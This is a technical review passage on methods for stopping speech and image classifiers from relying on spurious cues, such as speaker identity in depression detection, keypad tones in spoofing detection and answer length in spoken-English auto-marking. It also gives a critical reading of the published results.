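"Right for the right reasons", a method that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed in 2017, penalises a model for high attributions on parts of the input that a person has marked as irrelevant. With mᵢ = 1 for marked input values and 0 for the rest, a simple version of the loss for one recording is

L = L_task + λ × Σ mᵢ × (∂F/∂xᵢ)²

L_task is the ordinary training loss, F is the model's output and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To stop a spoofing detector from using clicks, a developer would mark the click in each training file's spectrogram.

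Marks are less useful for echo or channel noise, because a mark over the noise also covers the voice. The penalty also requires a gradient with respect to the cue. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (Gao, Gales and Knill, 2026) points out that the number of words in an answer has no such gradient, because a network that takes a waveform or a transcript never receives that number as an input.

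### Hiding who is speaking

Adversarial training sets two parts of a model against each other. An encoder turns the recording into an internal representation, from which one classifier predicts the diagnosis and another predicts the speaker. The speaker classifier learns to lower its own loss,

L_spk = −(1/N) × Σ log P(correct speaker | recording n)

while the encoder and the diagnosis classifier learn to lower

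L = L_diagnosis − λ × L_spk

Training therefore rewards the encoder when the speaker classifier fails. The same loss can discourage the encoder from keeping channel cues if the labels identify the microphone or recording site instead of the speaker. Ravi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Step Towards Preserving Speakers' Identity While Detecting Depression Via Speaker Disentanglement*, applied the speaker version to depression detection, partly to protect patients' privacy. *DepFlow* (2026) adds a second adversary that discourages the encoder from keeping information about the words.

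One difficulty is that L_spk has no upper limit, so training can become unstable. Ravi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing accuracy and privacy in speech-based depression detection through speaker disentanglement*, therefore also tried losses that push the speaker classifier towards giving all M speakers the same probability, 1/M. One of them adds the following to the diagnosis loss:

λ × −(1/N) × Σₙ Σₘ log P(speaker m | recording n)

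But a speaker classifier can return equal probabilities even if the encoder doesn't change. Ravi and colleagues had this problem with a squared-error version and added random noise to the target probabilities to prevent it. *SISER* (2026), a method for emotion recognition, first trains the speaker classifier with the encoder fixed, then trains the encoder to make that classifier as uncertain as possible.

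In depression data, removing identity completely would also remove the diagnosis, because each speaker has only one diagnosis. Suppose 30 of 100 training speakers are depressed. A representation that reveals only the diagnosis still narrows the candidates from 100 to 30 when the speaker is depressed, so the 100 probabilities can't be equal. λ therefore sets a compromise between removing identity and keeping the diagnosis. Emotion datasets mostly avoid this problem because each actor expresses several emotions. The problem would be worst with a site adversary if the site and the diagnosis always matched.

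In *Manifestation of depression in speech overlaps with characteristics used to represent and recognize speaker identity*, Dumpala, Dikaios and colleagues (2023) describe an overlap between the signs of depression in speech and the features that identify a speaker. Suppressing those features could also remove some of the signs of depression from the speech.

### Results for depression detection

*Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) tests adversarial training in a setting where the same 38 speakers appear in the training and test data, so a model can get the diagnosis right by recognising the speaker. After adversarial training, the model still identified the speaker 67.25% of the time, compared with 2.63% by chance, and classified depression with 94.78% accuracy. The training had evidently left enough speaker information for the shortcut to work. Models with near-perfect scores in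 this setting scored lower when identity cues were unavailable.

Using different speakers for training and testing prevents this shortcut without a special loss function. Ravi and colleagues did so on DAIC-WOZ, with 107 speakers for training and 35 others for validation. Adversarial training could still help by stopping the model from fitting the peculiarities of the 107 voices. Ravi and colleagues tried four losses on nine combinations of input features and network, and all 36 validation results improved. The table shows the best-scoring system they highlight for each loss. The scores are F1, averaged with equal weight over the depressed and non-depressed classes.

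| Input and loss | Validation, before | Validation, after | Test, before | Test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic measurements, equal probabilities (cross-entropy) | 0.694 | 0.801 | 0.515 | 0.460 |
| Waveform, adversarial | 0.694 | 0.790 | 0.426 | 0.469 |
| Whisper features, equal probabilities (KL divergence) | 0.669 | 0.790 | 0.432 | 0.464 |
| wav2vec 2.0 features, equal probabilities (squared error) | 0.683 | 0.762 | 0.493 | 0.540 |

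The first system achieved the paper's headline score of 0.80 on the validation data, but it did worse on the test set than the version without the extra loss. The validation gain also depended on how the researchers combined their five trained models. With a majority vote, the score rose from 0.694 to 0.801, but with averaged probabilities it rose only from 0.579 to 0.580. The best test score, 0.553, is attributed to this system in the paper's text but to a different system in its table.

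The average test score across all nine combinations rose from 0.464 to between 0.488 and 0.501, depending on the loss, and 30 of the 36 results improved. However, flipping a coin for each person would score about 0.48 if the test set has the same share of depressed people as the training and validation data (42 of 142). A small improvement around that level is weak evidence that the models became better at recognising depression.

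On EATD, a Mandarin dataset, adversarial training raised the F1 from 0.643 to 0.720 because the model found six of the 11 depressed speakers instead of four, with the same number of false alarms. In *Non-uniform Speaker Disentanglement For Depression Detection From Raw Speech Signals*, Wang, Ravi and Alwan (2023) varied the strength of the adversary between layers and found that making it stronger in the early layers helped. They report an F1 of 0.735 on DAIC-WOZ and a 50% drop in speaker-identification accuracy.

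Adversarial training can lower one measure of speaker identity without lowering another. When Ravi and colleagues used it with WavLM features, they got a de-identification score of 84%, which means the new representations were hard to match to the old ones. But the speakers became easier to tell apart within the new representations.

### Balancing groups of recordings

Two other methods sort the recordings into groups by class and cue. For a spoofing detector and a keypad tone, the groups are genuine with a tone, genuine without, spoofed with and spoofed without. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all recordings, so small groups count for little. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group:

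L = max over groups g of [(average loss in g) + C/√n_g]

Here n_g is the number of recordings in the group and C is a constant. The second term gives small groups extra priority. With C = 1, it adds 0.35 for a group of eight and 0.05 for a group of 392. In practice, the program trains on all groups at once and raises the weight of those with high losses. A large network can still fail because it may memorise the few examples without the shortcut, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation, which keeps the network's weights small.

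The other method, deep feature reweighting, retrains only the last layer. It keeps the rest of the network fixed, so each recording x has a fixed representation h(x), and it chooses new weights W and b to minimise

L = (1/|D|) × Σ loss(W·h(x) + b, y)

where D contains equal numbers of recordings from every group. This assumes that the network already computes the legitimate features and that its last layer merely gives the cue too much weight. It works best if D contains recordings that the network has not seen, since the network may have memorised the others.

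Both methods need examples of every group. ASVspoof 2017 has no genuine training recordings with a keypad tone, so a developer would first have to record or create some.

### Projecting the cue out of the representation

If a cue shifts the internal representation in a consistent direction, a developer can remove that component. One way to find the direction is to take recordings of a single class and subtract the average representation without the cue from the average with it. Using one class keeps the difference between the classes out of the result. With v as this direction, scaled to length 1, and z as the average representation without the cue, each representation h becomes

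h′ = h − [v·(h − z)] × v

For the keypad tone, the spoofed recordings alone would be enough, since some have a tone and others do not.

For example, suppose a representation has two numbers, the first for voice quality and the second for the tone, and z = (0, 0). If v = (0, 1), projection changes a recording with h = (2, 5) to (2, 0), which preserves the evidence from the voice. If the network mixes the two, so that v = (0.6, 0.8), the same recording becomes roughly (−1.1, 0.8), and the first number changes sign. Projection therefore works best when the directions of the cue and the legitimate evidence are at right angles. Any later training must also leave the layers before the projection unchanged, or the network may learn to encode the cue in a different direction.

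Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, call the projection P-ClArC and also describe a variant, RR-ClArC, which penalises sensitivity to the direction instead of removing it:

L = L_task + λ × (∇ₕF · v)²

This extends the penalty on marked regions to cues that have no fixed location in the input, such as a color cast in a picture or, presumably, echo in a recording.

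| Method | What the developer has to supply |
|---|---|
| Attribution penalty | Marks showing the cue's location in the training recordings |
| Adversarial removal | A speaker or channel label for each training recording |
| Group DRO | Class and cue labels for all training and validation recordings |
| Last-layer retraining | Class and cue labels for a small set with equal groups |
| Projection or direction penalty | Cue labels for some recordings, including one class with and without the cue |

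### A comparison on images

Delzer and Bender compared five corrections on the same faulty networks, using five image datasets and no speech. The cues were background brightness in synthetic squares, a watermark in celebrity faces sorted by smile, the person's gender in celebrity faces sorted by hair colour, the hospital's colour cast in tissue slides with and without cancer, and follicle size in images of ovarian follicles.

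They made two versions of every dataset except the follicles. In one version the cue matched 98% of the images in both classes, and in the other it did so in only one class. Each version had 1,000 images for training and validation, so the smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images. They measured accuracy in each of the four groups and averaged the results, so that following the cue doesn't raise a network's score. The table shows these scores averaged over the datasets.

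| Correction | All nine versions, true cue labels | Five versions, true cue labels | Same five, labels from SpRAy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| Projection | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| Direction penalty | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Counterfactual distillation | 84.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% (needs no cue labels) |

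Delzer and Bender class the last three corrections as explanation-based, and on average these did better than the other two. Counterfactual distillation alters each image slightly until the network changes its prediction. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the network must have reacted to something irrelevant, and the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

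The comparison favours this method in some ways. The teacher, a network trained on balanced data, stood in for a human expert and gave the method information that the others lacked. Bender also helped to develop the method. Last-layer retraining had to reuse training images, most of which the networks already classified perfectly, so there was little to learn from them. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that was already trained.

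"Explanation-based" is also a loose description, because the projection and the direction penalty don't use attributions when the true cue labels are available. They depend on attributions only when the labels come from SpRAy, which groups similar attribution maps. SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions, and the researchers usually had to draw the boundaries between groups by hand. In one small group, only 20% of SpRAy's labels were right. On the follicles, the direction penalty scored 79.8% with the true labels but 68.8% with SpRAy's, which was below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

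Poor validation data made the results worse. If a validation group has only two images, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a faulty setting can score 100% by luck. Speech developers with few recordings of a rare combination, such as patients recorded outside a clinic, would have the same problem.

No correction method was best in every test. On one version of the tissue slides, last-layer retraining reached 81.8%, while counterfactual distillation and the direction penalty did not improve on the original 75.4%.

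### Answer length in a speaking test

Gao and colleagues studied programs that mark spoken answers by learners of English. Human examiners tend to give long answers higher marks, so a program can learn to reward length, and a learner could raise their mark by repeating themselves at length. In an earlier study of essay marking, an essay that repeated the same paragraphs 37 times got the highest possible score from the program and the lowest from a human reader.

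They tested a text grader, which reads an automatic transcript, and an audio grader based on wav2vec 2.0. They trained both on the 39,490 answers in the Speak & Improve corpus's training set. The table gives rank correlations on the evaluation set of 300 submissions. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the answers in the same order.

| Source of the mark | With the human mark | With the number of words | With speaking time |
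|---|---|---|---|
| Human examiner | 1 | 0.659 | 0.450 |
| Text grader | 0.761 | 0.874 | Not given |
| Audio grader | 0.612 | 0.780 | 0.705 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, without training on the task | 0.755 | 0.733 | Not given |

The audio grader agreed with the examiners less well than the number of words did on its own.

Gao and colleagues regard a grader as relying on a shortcut if its marks follow length much more closely than human marks do. This test can give a false alarm. Human marks also vary for reasons that a grader can't predict, such as an examiner's mood. If a grader predicts everything it can and the rest of the human mark has nothing to do with length, then for ordinary correlations

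corr(prediction, length) = corr(human mark, length) / corr(prediction, human mark)

For the text grader, this gives 0.659 / 0.761 = 0.87, almost exactly the observed figure. Its high correlation with length could therefore come from accurate prediction rather than a fault. But Qwen's scores agreed with the examiners' about as well and correlated less with length, so a good grader doesn't need such a high correlation.

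Their correction adds a penalty to a loss based on rank correlations, ρ:

L = −ρ(prediction, human mark) + λ × ρ(prediction, length)

The program can measure length separately, so length doesn't have to be an input to the network. Ranks within a batch all have the same spread if there are no ties, so the loss is lowest when the grader orders the answers by

rank of human mark − λ × rank of length

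At λ = 0.13, an answer ranked ten places higher by length loses 1.3 places. The penalty offsets the effect of length by marking long answers down, which could be unfair to a learner who has a lot to say.

The text grader's correlation with the number of words fell to the human level at λ ≈ 0.13, and the audio grader's correlation with speaking time at λ ≈ 0.17. Gao and colleagues plot the corrected graders' accuracy but don't give figures. They describe it as competitive for the text grader, which started at 0.761, and report a moderate drop for the audio grader, which started at 0.612. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy more. The correlation with the transcription software's confidence hardly changed at first, which suggests that the penalty did not simply make the marks more random.

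They do not report testing either grader on answers padded with repetition. That test would show directly whether the penalty makes cheating harder, since a grader can match the human correlation on ordinary answers and still score an unusual answer higher because it is long.

### When the explanation changes but the model doesn't

A penalty on attributions can succeed on its own terms without changing what the model does. Suppose c is the loudness of a click, which is 0 in half of the training files and 1 in the other half, and a detector's output is

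F = 3c² − 2c³

The gradient is 6c − 6c², which is zero at both c = 0 and c = 1. A gradient penalty is therefore zero for every training file, and a gradient map shows no reliance on the click, but adding the click raises the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients with a click-free baseline would reveal this effect, as would pasting the click into a file.

Even if a correction stops a model from relying on one cue, the model can start relying on another. When Jouaiti and Ma evened out the loudness in TORGO, different features became the most important and the scores hardly changed. Delzer and Bender found extra cues by accident. In the tissue slides, SpRAy identified a black bar that appeared only in images of healthy tissue, and in the face pictures it often grouped people by background colour. A network that no longer uses the hospital's colour cast could still use the black bar, and a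 test that balances only the colour cast might not reveal this.

The group accuracies in the image study measure the model's behaviour directly, but only for the chosen cue and only on test images from the same collections as the training images.

None of the main studies here tested a corrected model on an independently collected dataset. Gao and colleagues used a single corpus and found the values of λ that match human marks on its evaluation set. Ravi and colleagues used new speakers from the same corpus. They worked with English and Mandarin recordings but trained separate models for each. *SISER* also keeps the test speakers separate but uses only IEMOCAP. In all of these tests, a model trained to ignore the speaker could still rely on the room or the microphone.
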